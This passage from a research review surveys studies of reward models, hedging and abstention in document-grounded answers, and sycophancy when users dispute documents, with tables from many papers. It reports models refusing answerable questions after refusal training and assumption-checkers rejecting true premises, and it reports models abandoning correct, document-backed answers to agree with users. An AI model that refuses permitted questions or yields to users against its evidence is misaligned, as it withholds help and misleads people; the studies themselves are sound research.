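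After this change, the reward models tended to score direct answers higher on questions they ranked correctly and hedged answers higher on questions they ranked wrongly. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test, remained 70.1%. This is good evidence for the measurement view because it shows that much of the penalty for hedging can be separated from the judgement of quality.

Statements of confidence were harder to correct. Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and checked whether a reward model's preferred level matched its accuracy. The correlation was between 0.00 and 0.35 for the original models. Removing the confidence directions completely raised it from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, presumably because this also removed useful information.

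The experiments covered questions with checkable answers, and nobody trained an assistant with the corrected scores. The hedge was also the least useful kind, a stock phrase that gives no reason for doubt. Reward models might score a more specific hedge differently, such as "It does not specify whether that includes the battery," which tells the owner exactly what is uncertain.

### Teaching reward models when to prefer an abstention

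For answers based on documents, a reward model has to assess whether the assistant should have answered at all. ContextualJudgeBench, the test on which RAGferee's reward models did well, covers four criteria: refusal, faithfulness, completeness and conciseness. This order makes sense as a list of priorities, because completeness doesn't improve an answer that the documents don't support, and conciseness matters little if the answer leaves out what the user needs.

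*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* adapts this framework into a strict order for legal questions. It adds the correctness of the legal conclusion and drops conciseness as too subjective. If the passages contain the answer, the rule compares two responses in these steps and stops at the first difference:

1. Prefer a response that attempts an answer to one that abstains.
2. Prefer the response with better support from the passages.
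3. Prefer the correct response.
4. Prefer the complete response.

If the passages lack the answer, the rule prefers an abstention to any attempt and considers nothing else.

The researchers started with 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. They paired each question with six sets of ten passages. Three sets contained the supporting passage and nine distractors, and the other three contained only distractors. Four models answered every version, and another model labelled the answers. The researchers then used the rule to turn the labelled answers into 1,220 preference pairs.

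Training on the original legal pairs raised Ministral-8B's accuracy at choosing the better response only from 59.3% to 61.9%, while training on the general pairs from ContextualJudgeBench raised it to 67.6%. The researchers attribute the small gain to length, because abstentions are usually much shorter than answers and a reward model can learn to recognise short replies instead of checking the passages. They rewrote the refusals and the rejected responses to resemble the good answers in length and structure, while keeping the original faults. Training on the rewritten pairs together with the general ones raised accuracy to 84.9%.

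The training also reduced a similar bias toward answering yes. Before training, Ministral-8B preferred "Yes" almost every time on yes-or-no questions about American housing law. It was right on 100% of the questions whose answer was yes and 0.3% of those whose answer was no. After training, it was right on 60.7% and 74.2%. Average accuracy on the two kinds of question rose from about 50% to 67%, but the model now got many of the yes questions wrong.

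No legal experts checked the labels, and the researchers did not test whether the reward models lead an assistant to write better answers. The rule can also miss the difference between a partial answer and a plain abstention. Suppose a labeller counts both "The document does not mention batteries" and the fuller partial answer as abstentions. The warranty doesn't settle the question, so the rule treats the two as tied, and the researchers discard ties. A reward model trained this way could learn to reject the confident yes without learning that the partial answer would help the owner more.

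### Teaching assistants to refuse, and refusing too much

Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, trained assistants directly to refuse when documents don't support an answer. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with the help of retrieved documents.) Their method, Trust-Align, builds about 19,000 preference pairs:

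1. Collect about 10,000 questions and combine them with relevant and irrelevant documents, which gives about 70,000 sets. Some contain no answer.
2. Write the preferred response. If the documents support at least one claim in the reference answer, GPT-4 joins the reference claims and citations into a reply. Otherwise the preferred response is a fixed refusal.
3. Find a rejected response. A fine-tuned Llama 2 model answers every set, and the researchers keep the worst half of its faulty answers. The faults include missing claims, bad or redundant citations, answers that should have been refusals, and refusals that should have been answers.
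4. Train the assistant on the pairs with DPO.

Without the examples of refusal, Llama 3 8B answered every question in one test, ASQA, even though the documents supported an answer to only 64% of them. With the examples, it answered 56%.

The next table shows what share of questions were answerable and what share Llama 3 8B answered. FRONT is an earlier method that trains models to cite sources. The answerable share for ExpertQA, a test unlike the training data, is calculated from the published scores of a model that answered every question.

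| Test | Answerable | Answered after FRONT | Answered after Trust-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 64% | 99% | 56% |
| QAMPARI | 30% | 100% | 22% |
| ELI5 | 21% | 100% | 16% |
| ExpertQA | about 31% | 99% | 16% |

Trust-Align comes much closer than FRONT to the right rate of answering, but it falls below that rate on every test, so the model must have refused some questions it could have answered. Song and colleagues report that a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, answered 89.0% of the answerable questions on ASQA after Trust-Align and 98.7% after FRONT.

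The loss in helpfulness was much greater on unfamiliar questions. The same small model answered only 7% of ExpertQA, so it must have refused at least three quarters of the answerable questions. Its overall trustworthiness score was still higher than FRONT's (49.0 versus 40.5), because the score averages correctness with refusals and citations, and its few answers had excellent citations. Users who supplied the right documents and were refused an answer would probably not consider the model trustworthy.

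A model can also refuse too much because of a shortcut in its training data. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on answerable questions that needed one fact and unanswerable questions that needed several. The model seems to have learned to recognise the type of question instead of reading the passage. It then declined 95.6% of answerable questions that needed several facts and answered 83.2% of unanswerable questions that needed one. Training it on their paired passages instead kept both rates below 14%.

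Trust-Align's fixed refusal apologises for not finding an answer and includes no claims or citations, so it is less informative than it needs to be. If the reference answer concerned only the battery, the method would teach the assistant to apologise and leave out the 24-month term. Raters could fairly mark that reply down as unhelpful, and their ratings would not be evidence that people dislike honesty about missing information.

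### How people respond to confident and hedged answers

Confident wording influences people. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025), bilingual participants saw difficult geography questions along with the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They couldn't see the AI's answer, so only the wording could affect their choice. They relied on confident openings at high rates in every language. People rely even more on plain statements with no expression of confidence, and many assistants' answers are worded this way.

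Such trust is often misplaced. When Rathi and colleagues prompted models to express confidence, 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, as were 49% of Llama 3.1 8B's. More hedging did not necessarily make readers more careful. GPT-4o hedged most in Japanese, but participants were more likely to ignore a hedge in Japanese than in English. Readers who are used to hedges may treat them as politeness.

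Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, examined the hedges that models write without being asked. They gave five open models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version missing a key detail. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of the incomplete questions and answered the rest, usually without mentioning that anything was missing. Across both versions, 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge.

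Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40% of the time, so a hedge was some evidence of an error. But hedges were too rare to be a good guide. Given one wrong and one right answer chosen at random, a reader guessing from the wording which was wrong would succeed about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged hedging, and the models had no documents to consult. Still, a reader who mostly ignored hedges like these would lose little information.

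The most useful evidence on whether better hedges would help comes from an experiment by Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*. In their puzzle task, a person who can see the target pattern tells an AI which pieces to place, but can't see the pieces that the AI is choosing from. The researchers showed 210 participants recordings of this task and asked whether they would accept each of the AI's moves. About 64% of the moves were wrong. Each participant saw one of five versions:

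| What participants saw | Wrong moves accepted | Correct moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 78% | 79% |
| Message and a description of the chosen piece | 57% | 79% |
| Message, description and well-placed hedges | 36% | 74% |
| Message, description and hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 50% | 60% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 30% | 65% |

With only the original message, participants couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. The description helped because they could compare it with what they had asked for, much as the owner could compare a quoted clause with the question about the battery. Adding well-placed hedges led participants to accept even fewer errors and to judge moves about as well as those who could see the board.

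The researchers had used the correct answers to place those hedges, attaching them to about half of the wrong moves and none of the correct ones. No real assistant could do this reliably. For the more realistic version, they asked GPT-4.1 how likely each piece was to be the intended one and added a hedge when its estimates were widely spread. This put hedges on 29 wrong moves and 13 correct ones, so 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, hardly more than the 64% of all moves that were wrong.

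These hedges did more harm than good compared with the description alone. Acceptance of correct moves that received a hedge fell from 87% to 49%. Acceptance also rose from 56% to 62% for wrong moves that received no hedge, perhaps because participants were reassured when they saw none. Both figures rest on few moves, and the overall differences from the description alone were not statistically significant. Poelitz and colleagues also measured what participants said they would do, not what they did in a live task.

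GPT-4.1's estimates spread out when instructions were vague, as they should. But when the board contained pieces that resembled the target, the estimates hardly changed even though errors rose from 19% to 50%, because the model often became confident about the wrong piece. The warranty's coverage clause could mislead an assistant in the same way, since it gives a definite term for something very close to what the owner asked about.

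Raters may be right to prefer direct answers when an assistant's hedges are barely related to its errors, because people who heed those hedges lose good answers. When the hedges are well placed, the same preference removes warnings that would have helped. A rater who never learns which answers were correct can't distinguish these cases, and neither can a reward model trained on that rater's votes. The problem is easier in one respect when the assistant works from a document. It can report that a warranty never mentions batteries without estimating its own confidence, and the owner can check that report by reading the warranty.

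## When the user disputes the document

When told "The document does not mention batteries," the device's owner might insist, "I'm sure the battery is covered for two years." The warranty still doesn't mention batteries, so a grounded answer should stay the same. Models often change their answers under this kind of pressure, and researchers have two explanations.

One explanation is approval-seeking. Training on human preferences rewards agreement, so a model learns to agree with the user regardless of the evidence. The other is overweighting, where a model gives too much weight to any claim in its prompt. On this account, the owner's opinion sways the model because the model treats it as stronger evidence than it is, and a remark attributed to a textbook would sway it too.

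The two explanations make different predictions. If models seek approval, a claim should have the most influence when it comes from the user, and less when the user will never see the answer. If models give claims too much weight, a textbook's claim should have at least as much influence as the user's, the effect should grow with the apparent reliability of the source, and it shouldn't matter who reads the answer. Developers might fix approval-seeking by changing what they reward. Overweighting is harder to fix, because a model that learns to discount its users' claims may also learn to discount those in documents.

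### The evidence from preference votes

The evidence for approval-seeking goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which analysed the helpfulness votes in a public dataset from Anthropic. The study described each pair of answers by 23 features and used logistic regression to estimate how each feature affects an answer's chance of being preferred when the others stay the same. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the most predictive features. Truthfulness also improved an answer's chances, so the votes did not favour flattery alone.

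*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrows this finding. It examines three collections of votes, including the Anthropic one, and accounts for whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the difference varied in size between collections. The largest differences often appeared where agreement was appropriate, and preferring an answer that agrees with a user who is right is not a mistake.

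A model rewarded for agreeing with users could learn either to please them or to treat what they say as true. Both habits would produce the same answers in training, so even a strong reward for agreement wouldn't show which one the model had learned. Only experiments on trained models can distinguish the two, whatever stage of training the habit comes from.

### Climate claims under pressure

In *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond when a user disputes a document. They took 770 claims from two US National Climate Assessments, reports in which experts rate their confidence in each claim as very high, high, medium or low. They then asked 19 open models, with between 0.27 billion and 32 billion parameters, to choose the rating the experts had given each claim.

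Each model saw each claim with four amounts of evidence:

- the claim alone
- the claim and a description of the evidence for it
- the claim, the evidence, and a list of uncertainties and research gaps
- all of these and the experts' explanation of their confidence

The researchers combined these with four user settings to make 16 conditions. In the neutral setting, the user only asked for the rating. In the other three, the user claimed to know the field and called the evidence weak, challenged the rating as too high or too low, or reported that several researchers disagreed with it. In these three settings, the user argued for low confidence if the experts' confidence was high or very high, and for very high confidence if it was medium or low.

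Given only the claim and no pressure, Mistral-7B chose the experts' rating 52.9% of the time. When the user appealed to other researchers, its accuracy fell to 4.3%. The table shows how accuracy under that appeal changed as evidence was added.

| Model | Claim alone | With evidence | With research gaps | With experts' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.3% | 38.1% | 35.8% | 58.6% |
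| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.4% | 26.6% | 29.2% | 56.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.3% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 49.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.9% | 16.6% | 11.7% | 47.3% |

Mistral-7B's sharp fall to 4.3% isn't a failure of grounding, because the model had no document in that condition. The only evidence in the prompt was the user's report that researchers disagreed, and giving that some weight is reasonable. The last column is more worrying. The experts' explanation normally uses the standard terms for confidence, so it largely reveals the answer, yet Mistral-7B still got more than four in ten wrong. It might have made some of those errors without any pressure.

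Adding the research gaps lowered accuracy in three of the four models. Koneru and colleagues suggest that presenting uncertainty on its own leaves more room to reinterpret the evidence in the user's favour. The design of the test makes this likely, because experts rated their confidence as high or very high for 76% of the claims, and for all of these the user argued that it should be low. A list of research gaps also supports low confidence, and only the experts' explanation shows that they had considered the gaps and were confident anyway. Where the user argued for very high confidence, the gaps should have helped the model resist, so comparing the two groups of claims would test this account.

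Similarly, if a warranty stated that "coverage of some components may vary", an owner who insisted that the battery was covered could cite that clause. A document that states its limits may therefore be easier to dispute than one that omits them.

Models also differed in which kind of pressure lowered their accuracy most. Llama-3.1-8B lost little accuracy when the user appealed to researchers (31.8% to 28.3% with the claim alone), but a sceptical challenge reduced it to 14.7%. Larger models were not always more resistant. With the claim alone, Gemma-3-1B and Gemma-3-4B both scored 0.0% under the appeal to researchers, while the smaller Gemma-3-270M scored 54.2% with or without it. The smallest model's answers probably depended little on the prompt, since answering "high" to every question would score 53.9%. Qwen2.5-32B scored 36% with the claim alone and 66.5% with all the evidence.

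Koneru and colleagues also measured how widely each model spread its probabilities over the four ratings. Gemma-3-4B's probabilities were tightly concentrated in every condition, so they showed very little sign of doubt even in the one where the model was always wrong.

These results show that a model can give way to the user even when it has the document, but they can't separate approval-seeking from overweighting the user's claim. The user's message contains an opinion, a claim to expertise or outside support, and an instruction to "rate it accordingly". A model could give way because of approval-seeking, because it overweights the claim, or because it follows the instruction. The test also covers only one subject and one user message at a time, and the largest model tested is much smaller than today's leading ones.

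### The wording of the question

A user can influence an answer without disputing anything, by wording a question so that it assumes an answer. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) varied the wording of health questions while keeping the documents the same. One neutral question was "Can dupixent treat eczema?" It can, so in the contrary version the user mentioned hearing this, expressed disbelief, and asked the model to agree. For treatments that don't work, the user in the contrary version mentioned a doctor's recommendation and asked how the treatment works.

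The table shows how often answers matched the medical consensus on 27 general health questions. The document columns are based on 229 documents that human assessors had judged correct and useful, supplied one at a time.

| Model | No document, neutral | No document, contrary | Document, neutral | Document, contrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 66.7% | 98.2% | 93.0% |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 66.7% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
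| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4% | 63.0% | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| Phi-4 | 66.7% | 55.5% | 96.5% | 91.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.6% | 59.2% | 93.9% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.0% | 51.8% | 92.6% | 84.3% |

A good document removed all of the effect in GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Haiku and more than half of it in three other models. It helped DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B much less, since the contrary wording still lowered that model's score by 8.3 points with a document, compared with 11.2 without one. These results are more encouraging than the climate ones, perhaps because the user's message didn't include an instruction to change the answer and the documents addressed the question directly. The figures without a document are rough, since GPT-4.1's fall from 88.9% to 66.7% amounts to only six questions.

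Amirshahi and colleagues report that models consistently do best when the question leans towards the truth and worst when it leans away, but some of their results on 22 questions about COVID-19 don't fit this pattern. With a helpful document, GPT-5 scored 86.0% on questions that leaned towards the truth, compared with 94.8% on neutral questions and 95.8% on questions that leaned away from it. The wording of a question affects the answer, but doesn't always pull it towards the user's view.

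Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested subtler changes in *Framing QA*. Their benchmark gives a model a fixed text from law, finance or medicine and asks about it in dozens of ways. (It also includes instructions for simulated robots.) In one text, someone wants to bring a small claims case against a national chain, and the correct category is "courts". Some versions of the question name that category, and others name a wrong one, as in "Is this a consumer question?"

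On multiple-choice questions, nine open models scored 55% to 62% with neutral wording. They scored 70% to 90% when the question named the correct answer, and 48% to 62% when it named a wrong one. Two of the models, Mistral 24B and Phi-4, scored slightly higher when the question named a wrong answer than when the wording was neutral. Naming a wrong answer seems to have been the main cause of lower scores. Llama 3.1 8B scored 34.3% when the question named a wrong answer, but 76.6% when it cited a misleading reason without naming one.

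Kim and colleagues also counted how often a model answered every version of a question about the same text correctly. No model ever did so on yes-or-no questions. A perfect set of answers was unlikely, because each text had more than 54 such versions and the models' average accuracy on them was only 52% to 61%, when guessing would give about 50%. On multiple-choice questions, the rate ranged from 1.4% to 35.2%.

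The researchers attribute the effect to assumptions built into the question rather than to social pressure. That is plausible, since "Is this a consumer question?" expresses no opinion for a model to agree with. The effect counts against approval-seeking as a full explanation, but it doesn't show that models treat claims as evidence, because mentioning an answer may be enough to make a model more likely to give it.

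### Claims from users, experts and tools

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) report the most direct test of the two explanations in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They tested four recent models, two from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra) and two from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5). The researchers took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a sentence supporting a plausible wrong answer. They kept the wrong answer the same and changed only who or what endorsed it: the user, a friend of the user, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources, or a lookup tool that the model itself called.

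Sources that seemed credible changed the models' answers far more often than the user did. The researchers described a source as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, and the models followed it more often as the percentage rose. In another test, the user and an outside source backed different wrong answers in the same prompt. When models changed their answers, they chose the source's answer more often than the user's, in many cases by a large margin.

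All of this fits overweighting better than approval-seeking. But one result suggests that users have some special influence, because models followed an unsupported claim more often when the user made it than when the user quoted it from a friend or stranger.

The researchers then tested whether it matters who will see the answer. In one condition, they told the model that the user would see its answer and could respond. In the other, they said only a private grader would see it. The user's false belief shifted answers by a similar amount in both. To check that the models had understood who would see the answer, the researchers added a second decision to the prompt. One option, called RELAY, earned points only if the user received the response, while another, called SAFE, earned a fixed number of points either way, so the best choice could depend on the condition.

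The private-grader test is good evidence against the idea that models calculate how to please whoever is reading. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the habit of agreeing came from approval, because a model that learned in training to agree with users might keep doing so when no user is watching. In both conditions, the models were also told that only factual correctness affected the score, which may have removed much of the reason to seek approval from the user or the grader.

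Following a false claim isn't always a mistake. Shapira and colleagues argue that an update should be judged by the evidence available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be right. Bayes' rule shows why. As an invented example, suppose a question has ten options, and a model gives its own answer an 80% chance of being right and a rival answer 10%. A source that is right 90% of the time, and whose errors fall evenly on the nine wrong options, then names the rival. The odds become:

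rival : original = (0.1 × 0.9) : (0.8 × 0.1 ÷ 9) ≈ 10 : 1

The model should switch, even if the source is wrong this time. If the claim instead comes from a user who is right 30% of the time, the same calculation gives odds of about 1 to 2, and the model should keep its answer. A model that overweights the user's claim would switch in this case too.

The experiment measured trust in the description of a source, because the models had no passage to read and no reasoning to check. For the textbook, they saw only a sentence saying that a standard textbook gives a certain answer, and the tool returned only the answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model would follow a warranty when the owner disputes it.

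It does reveal a possible weakness, though, because most models were nearly as likely to follow a user who reported a tool's result as to follow the tool itself. An assistant might therefore agree with an owner who wrote "The manufacturer's website says batteries are covered" but not with one who wrote "I'm sure it's covered."

In Shapira and colleagues' tests on two smaller open models, one result fits approval-seeking better than overweighting evidence. Some prompts expressed a wish instead of a belief, such as "I'd be pleased if you said {b}", where {b} stands for an answer. A wish is no evidence about the right answer, so it shouldn't affect a model that only overweights evidence. Yet Qwen2.5-7B gave way to wishes 73.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the standard expressions of belief and doubt. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were almost equal (57.7% and 57.4%). The two sets of prompts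 differ in other ways, and mentioning an answer may be enough to make a model more likely to give it. Still, overweighting evidence can't be the whole explanation for these models.

### How certain the model was

Models should also find it easier to change an answer that they were unsure of. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured this in seven models. They asked each model the same ten-option question many times, usually 100, and calculated the entropy of its answers:

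H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the share of attempts that gave a particular answer, and the sum covers all the answers. H is 0 if every attempt gives the same answer, and 1 if the attempts are split evenly between two answers.

In a separate conversation, each model answered a four-option version of the question. It then chose between its original answer and a new wrong option. The table shows how often the seven models switched, on average.

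| Subject | Same answer every time (H = 0) | Answers varied (H > 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% |

Uncertainty made switching more common in every subject. The effect was largest in economics, where Llama 3.3 70B switched 7.0% of the time when it had been consistent and 77.2% when it had not. Guo and colleagues compare switching under uncertainty to what psychologists call informational influence, in which people yield because someone else may know better. They call yielding at H = 0 "pure sycophancy" and compare it to normative influence, in which people yield to avoid conflict.

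The pattern under uncertainty fits a model that weighs a new claim against its prior knowledge. On some subjects, however, uncertainty explains only a small part of the switching. On diagnosis questions, for example, models switched 31.3% of the time overall and 29.0% of the time when the uncertain cases are left out.

The remaining switches are probably not all sycophancy. In the main experiment, the prompt asked the model to "consider" the new option but did not say that the user believed it, so the model had no stated opinion to agree with. Switching after 100 identical answers is still a failure. Consistent models also switched more often when the new option was more plausible, and some did so when a physician or a panel of economists had suggested it, so the apparent strength of the claim probably mattered. Guo and colleagues did not compare the models with versions from before preference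 training, so their experiment can't show that this training caused the switching.

### Resisting users and resisting corrections

If deference to users is part of a general habit of following claims, reducing it should also make models less willing to accept good corrections. To test this, Shapira and colleagues added questions that a model had first answered wrongly, each paired with a claim that gave the correct answer. These made up half of the questions. The table shows how often two of the models adopted the claimed answer.

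| Model | Claims from the user | Claims from credible sources |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 accepted 27% of the claims from credible sources. Half of the claims were correct, so it accepted at most about 54% of the correct ones, even if it rejected all the false ones. Sonnet 5 accepted 98%, so it must have accepted at least 96% of the false ones. Neither model distinguished well between claims that would improve its answer and claims that would make it worse, although Opus 5 would look much better on a test of sycophancy alone.

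Opus 5's low rate may be more sensible than it looks, because the model usually had only a sentence in the prompt saying that a textbook or professor supported an answer, and anyone can type such a sentence. It might change its answer much more often if it could read the textbook page. The experiment shows a trade-off between resisting users and accepting claims attributed to a source. There is likely also a trade-off between resisting users and following documents, but this has not been demonstrated.

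Differences between models could have other causes, such as how firmly each one holds its first answer. The researchers therefore changed the behaviour of individual models, for example with instructions to resist users' mistaken suggestions. These instructions mentioned only the user, but they made models less likely to follow credible sources as well as less likely to give way to users, and the two drops were closely correlated (0.87 for the four recent models). One instruction reduced how often Llama-3.1-8B gave way to users from 57.4% to 21.8%, but it also reduced the model's score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, from 62.4% to 37.2%.

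To find out whether the two behaviours share a mechanism, the researchers removed a tiny part of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, in these steps:

1. Collect 512 examples in which the model abandons a correct answer because the user doubts it or suggests another.
2. Collect 512 examples of ordinary behaviour to protect, such as answering neutral questions and following instructions.
3. For each weight w (one of the billions of numbers that determine the model's output), estimate how setting it to zero would change the loss on each example. A higher loss means that the response becomes less probable.
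4. Protect the weights that matter most to ordinary behaviour. Among the rest, set to zero the 1,000 whose removal should do most to make giving way less probable.

The estimate in step 3 is:

change in loss ≈ −w × (slope of the loss with respect to w)

Setting 1,000 selected weights to zero, about one in ten million, reduced the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B gave way to users from 57.4% to 37.5%, and the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 51.3% to 29.4%. Scores on most general tests changed little. Setting 1,000 random weights of similar size to zero had almost no effect.

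None of the examples used to choose the weights contained a claim from an outside source, but the models became less responsive to such claims too. The next table shows how far a claim shifted the model towards the claimed answer, measured as the change in that answer's log odds.

| Claim | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, from the user | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
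| Correct, from the user | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| False, from a reliable source | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| Correct, from a reliable source | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

In Llama, the intervention reduced the influence of false claims from users by 35% and that of correct claims from reliable sources by 53%. It therefore weakened useful corrections more than the behaviour it was meant to reduce. In Qwen, the reductions were 42% and 25%, which is a better result. The trade-off occurs in both models, but its size varies enough to suggest that developers could reduce it.

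This is the strongest evidence that following users and following other sources depend on the same mechanism, because it comes from changing the models rather than only observing them. However, when the researchers chose 1,000 weights using only claims from reliable sources, only about a third were also in the original selection. Repeating the original selection with new examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so some of the weights may be specific to following users.

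The removal also had no consistent effect on other kinds of sycophancy, such as excessive praise for a user's poem or agreement with their view of a personal conflict. Overweighting better explains most changes to factual answers, but approval-seeking may still explain flattery.

### Checking the assumptions in a question

One apparent way around the trade-off is to have the model check the user's assumptions before answering. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) tested several such methods on four sets of questions. Some methods prompted the model to look for false assumptions, while others extracted each assumption and checked it separately. The researchers also included questions with true assumptions, which many evaluations omit or include too rarely.

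Methods that were better at catching false assumptions tended to be worse at answering ordinary questions, because they "corrected" assumptions that were true. To estimate the overall effect, Wang and colleagues examined 100 questions from real conversations with chat assistants and found false assumptions in about 13. They weighted the scores accordingly:

overall score = 0.13 × score on false assumptions + 0.87 × score on true assumptions

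Simply answering the question was the best method by this measure, even though it rarely caught a false assumption. The 13% comes from a small sample of general conversations, and the researchers note that the share could be higher in fields like medicine and law, where users often know less.

The weak point was checking whether assumptions were true. On questions built from a public database of facts, Gemini 3 Flash with web search correctly rejected 93.7% of false assumptions but accepted only 76.3% of true ones. Given 100 questions with one assumption each, 13 of them false, it would catch 12 of the false ones and wrongly reject 21 true ones. On questions about cancer, it accepted only 31% of true assumptions. Supplying a few relevant passages helped some smaller models, but Gemini accepted more true assumptions with no passages than with supplied ones.

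Wang and colleagues found that the checkers often rejected assumptions they couldn't prove. This is especially risky when an assistant works from a document, because a document leaves out far more than it contradicts. The owner's question, "My battery is covered for two years, right?", assumes something the warranty neither supports nor rules out. A checker that treats unproven assumptions as false would lead the assistant to reply, "No, your battery isn't covered." The assistant would have resisted the user, but its answer would have no more support in the warranty than a confident yes.

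## Which training stage makes models depart from their sources?

Most experiments on user pressure test finished models, so they can't show which part of training taught a model to give in. Changing the preference data should help most if preference training causes this behavior, but it won't be enough if the behavior is there before preference training starts.

A few developers publish a copy of their model, called a checkpoint, after each stage of training. The stages are usually pretraining, SFT and preference training, which often uses DPO. Some developers then add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which mainly rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. Giving every checkpoint the same test shows at which stage a behaviour appears, but not whether the method or the data caused it, because both change between stages.

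### Sycophancy at each checkpoint

Researchers have mostly blamed preference training for sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked this on the checkpoints of three open models: SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. They used three benchmarks, each for a different kind of sycophancy:

- SycEval disputes a model's answers to maths and medical questions. The score is how often the model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one.
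- Perez presents a user who describes their background and opinions, then asks which of two positions the model supports. The score is how often the model sides with the user, so 50% is neutral.
- ELEPHANT asks for personal advice. The score averages how often the model validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance, or accepts a questionable assumption.

| Benchmark | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
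|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Perez | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Perez | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
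| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

After SFT, every model's score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Three of those four increases were in OLMo 3.

Ratios like these can understate the importance of the later stages. A neutral score on Perez is 50%, so it is fairer to compare only the points above 50%. OLMo 3 was 29.6 points above neutral after SFT and 43.5 points above it at the end, so the SFT model had 68% of the final excess, not the 85% that the raw scores suggest. Most of the later rise came from RLVR (81.8% to 93.5%) rather than DPO (79.6% to 81.8%).

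Some of the behaviour appears before SFT. The base models abandoned correct answers more often than the later versions in the table, and they sided with the user about 72% of the time. Nobody had yet rewarded these models for pleasing anyone, so approval-seeking is a poor explanation, and a tendency to overweight claims in the prompt fits better. The base models' SycEval scores may be too high, though, because the prompt Yang and colleagues used to dispute these models' answers ended with "Revised Answer:", which invites a change.

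They also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They recorded each final model's internal activations for answers that agreed with a user and answers that disagreed, and treated the average difference as the sycophancy direction. They then measured how strongly each training example activated that direction. On average, SFT and preference examples scored the same in SmolLM3, SFT examples scored higher in Tülu 3, and preference examples scored higher in OLMo 3. But SFT used 7 to 43 times as many examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in every family were from SFT.

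This is weaker evidence than the benchmark scores. Counting examples gives every example equal weight, but DPO learns from the difference between chosen and rejected answers, and the chosen answers scored higher in all three families. The top datasets also contained many words like "pleased" and "glad", so the direction may partly represent a warm tone. In OLMo 3, strengthening the direction hardly changed the sycophancy of written answers (from 27.2 to 28.0 on a 100-point scale).

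A more serious difficulty is that other models, which had already been through preference training, wrote much of the SFT data. A model could therefore learn to flatter during SFT by imitating one that had learned flattery from human votes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. If that happened, developers would still need to change the SFT data, but the votes would be part of the cause.

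### Documents that contradict the model's beliefs

A model can also depart from a document without pressure from a user. The paired documents from Zahraei and colleagues test this, because the prompt contains only a request for a one-sentence summary and no opinion. In each of the 940 pairs, the confirming version makes a claim that fits the model's existing beliefs, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun, and the opposing version makes one that contradicts them, such as that the Sun orbits the Earth. Each version presents its claim as the conclusion of a large study.

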